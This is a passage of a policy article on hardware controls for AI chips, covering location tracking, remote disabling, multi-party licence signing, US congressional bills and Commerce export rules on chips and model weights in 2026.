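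CSIS gives two examples from outside AI. Spain, Portugal and Switzerland have reconsidered buying the American F-35 fighter, partly because of its cost and partly because they worry about American control through its software. In the 1990s the National Security Agency backed the Clipper chip, which would have put encryption keys accessible to the government into consumer devices. European and Asian firms sold alternatives by advertising their privacy, and American technology companies lost business.

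A location signal is much milder than either, since it does not expose a customer's data or stop a machine from working. The F-35 is a closer match for Foster's licence, because a foreign hospital or ministry would depend on another government's goodwill to keep its computers running. Nvidia's overseas cloud customers will soon provide better evidence than these analogies. If they accept Fleet Intelligence without moving to other suppliers, buyers of thousands of chips will tolerate at least tracking.

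Nvidia has less to lose in China now than in 2025. Its revenue from Chinese data centres is close to zero, according to *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters report in The Standard. The report describes the company's new openness to government limits as a notable shift. Nvidia could still lose customers in Europe, the Gulf and Southeast Asia, where CSIS expects some to look for suppliers they consider neutral.

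### Who would hold the key

People who object to locked chips worry about who controls the chips as well as about sales. A GPU's owner can currently decide which programs it runs. If the chip required signed permission, whoever signed it would make that decision. For Nvidia's chips, that would probably be Nvidia, a government, or Nvidia acting on a government's orders.

That power could be used for purposes nobody intended. A government could switch off the chips in a rival country's hospitals during a trade dispute, and a vendor could refuse to approve software that made it easier for customers to move to a competitor. CSIS adds that a chip regularly contacting an outside server gives hackers another way in.

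Supporters of on-chip controls answer that the controls can be narrow. The Chip Security Act as written in June, for example, covers only exported data-centre chips, and it provides for locating them but does not direct anyone to disable them. The objection has little force against that Act but applies more strongly to Foster's plan. He first wanted powers both to locate and to disable chips, and he expects to ask for the second within about a year of winning the first, which suggests that narrow controls may not stay narrow.

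The other answer is to require several parties to sign each licence together. Petrie suggested this mainly to protect the key from theft, but it would also limit abuse. Suppose five governments share the signing power and a chip needs signatures from any three. One or two governments could not unlock a chip by themselves. They also could not switch off a rival's chips by refusing to sign, because the others could still renew the licence. If all five signatures were necessary, any single government could shut down every chip.

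Changing the threshold therefore reduces one kind of abuse but makes another easier, and three of five is a reasonable compromise in theory. In practice, the five would have to include governments that distrust one another, or China would see the scheme as American control despite the additional signatures.

Neither answer would work well for a check on models. Shared signing works for a simple question, such as whether a chip is where its owner said it would be. Deciding which models to approve is much harder, and every refusal would stop an owner from running particular software. A model check would be the widest power anyone has proposed putting in these chips, and it would affect home users as well as exporters.

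### No duty on inference software

None of the chip measures before Congress at the end of 2026 would require developers of llama.cpp, vLLM or any other inference engine to add a misuse check. To control who gets computing power, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more say over export decisions, the Match Act would press allies to restrict the machines that make chips, and the Remote Access Security Act would let Commerce regulate Chinese companies that rent American chips abroad.

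Other AI bills target developers. Lau and colleagues describe a planned revision of the FRONTIER Act that would expand safety incident reporting and add audits for AI systems that help build their successors. They also describe a proposal from a business leaders' group to let the government halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. A halt order could stop a company from offering a model or a host from serving it, but it would not stop someone from running a copy on a laptop. A state or foreign law might still impose a duty on engines in another way, such as through general rules on dangerous products.

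The US Commerce Department has dropped its only export control on model weights. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 removed the licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models, according to *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight. The rule replaced the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the Trump administration had said it would not enforce.

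The new rule instead requires a licence to supply advanced chips to data centres anywhere in the world that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. It also adds licence requirements for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and several other destinations. Software associated with the controlled chips also needs permission to leave the country, but the rule does not require the software to inspect what people do with it.

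Remote access is the closest these rules come to regulating use, and even there the test is the customer's nationality. A Chinese company could need a licensed data centre to run a harmless translation model, while an American company could rent the same GPUs to run an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. CSIS notes that location checks reveal little about who a chip serves, since one in Singapore might serve an American university or a Chinese military contractor.
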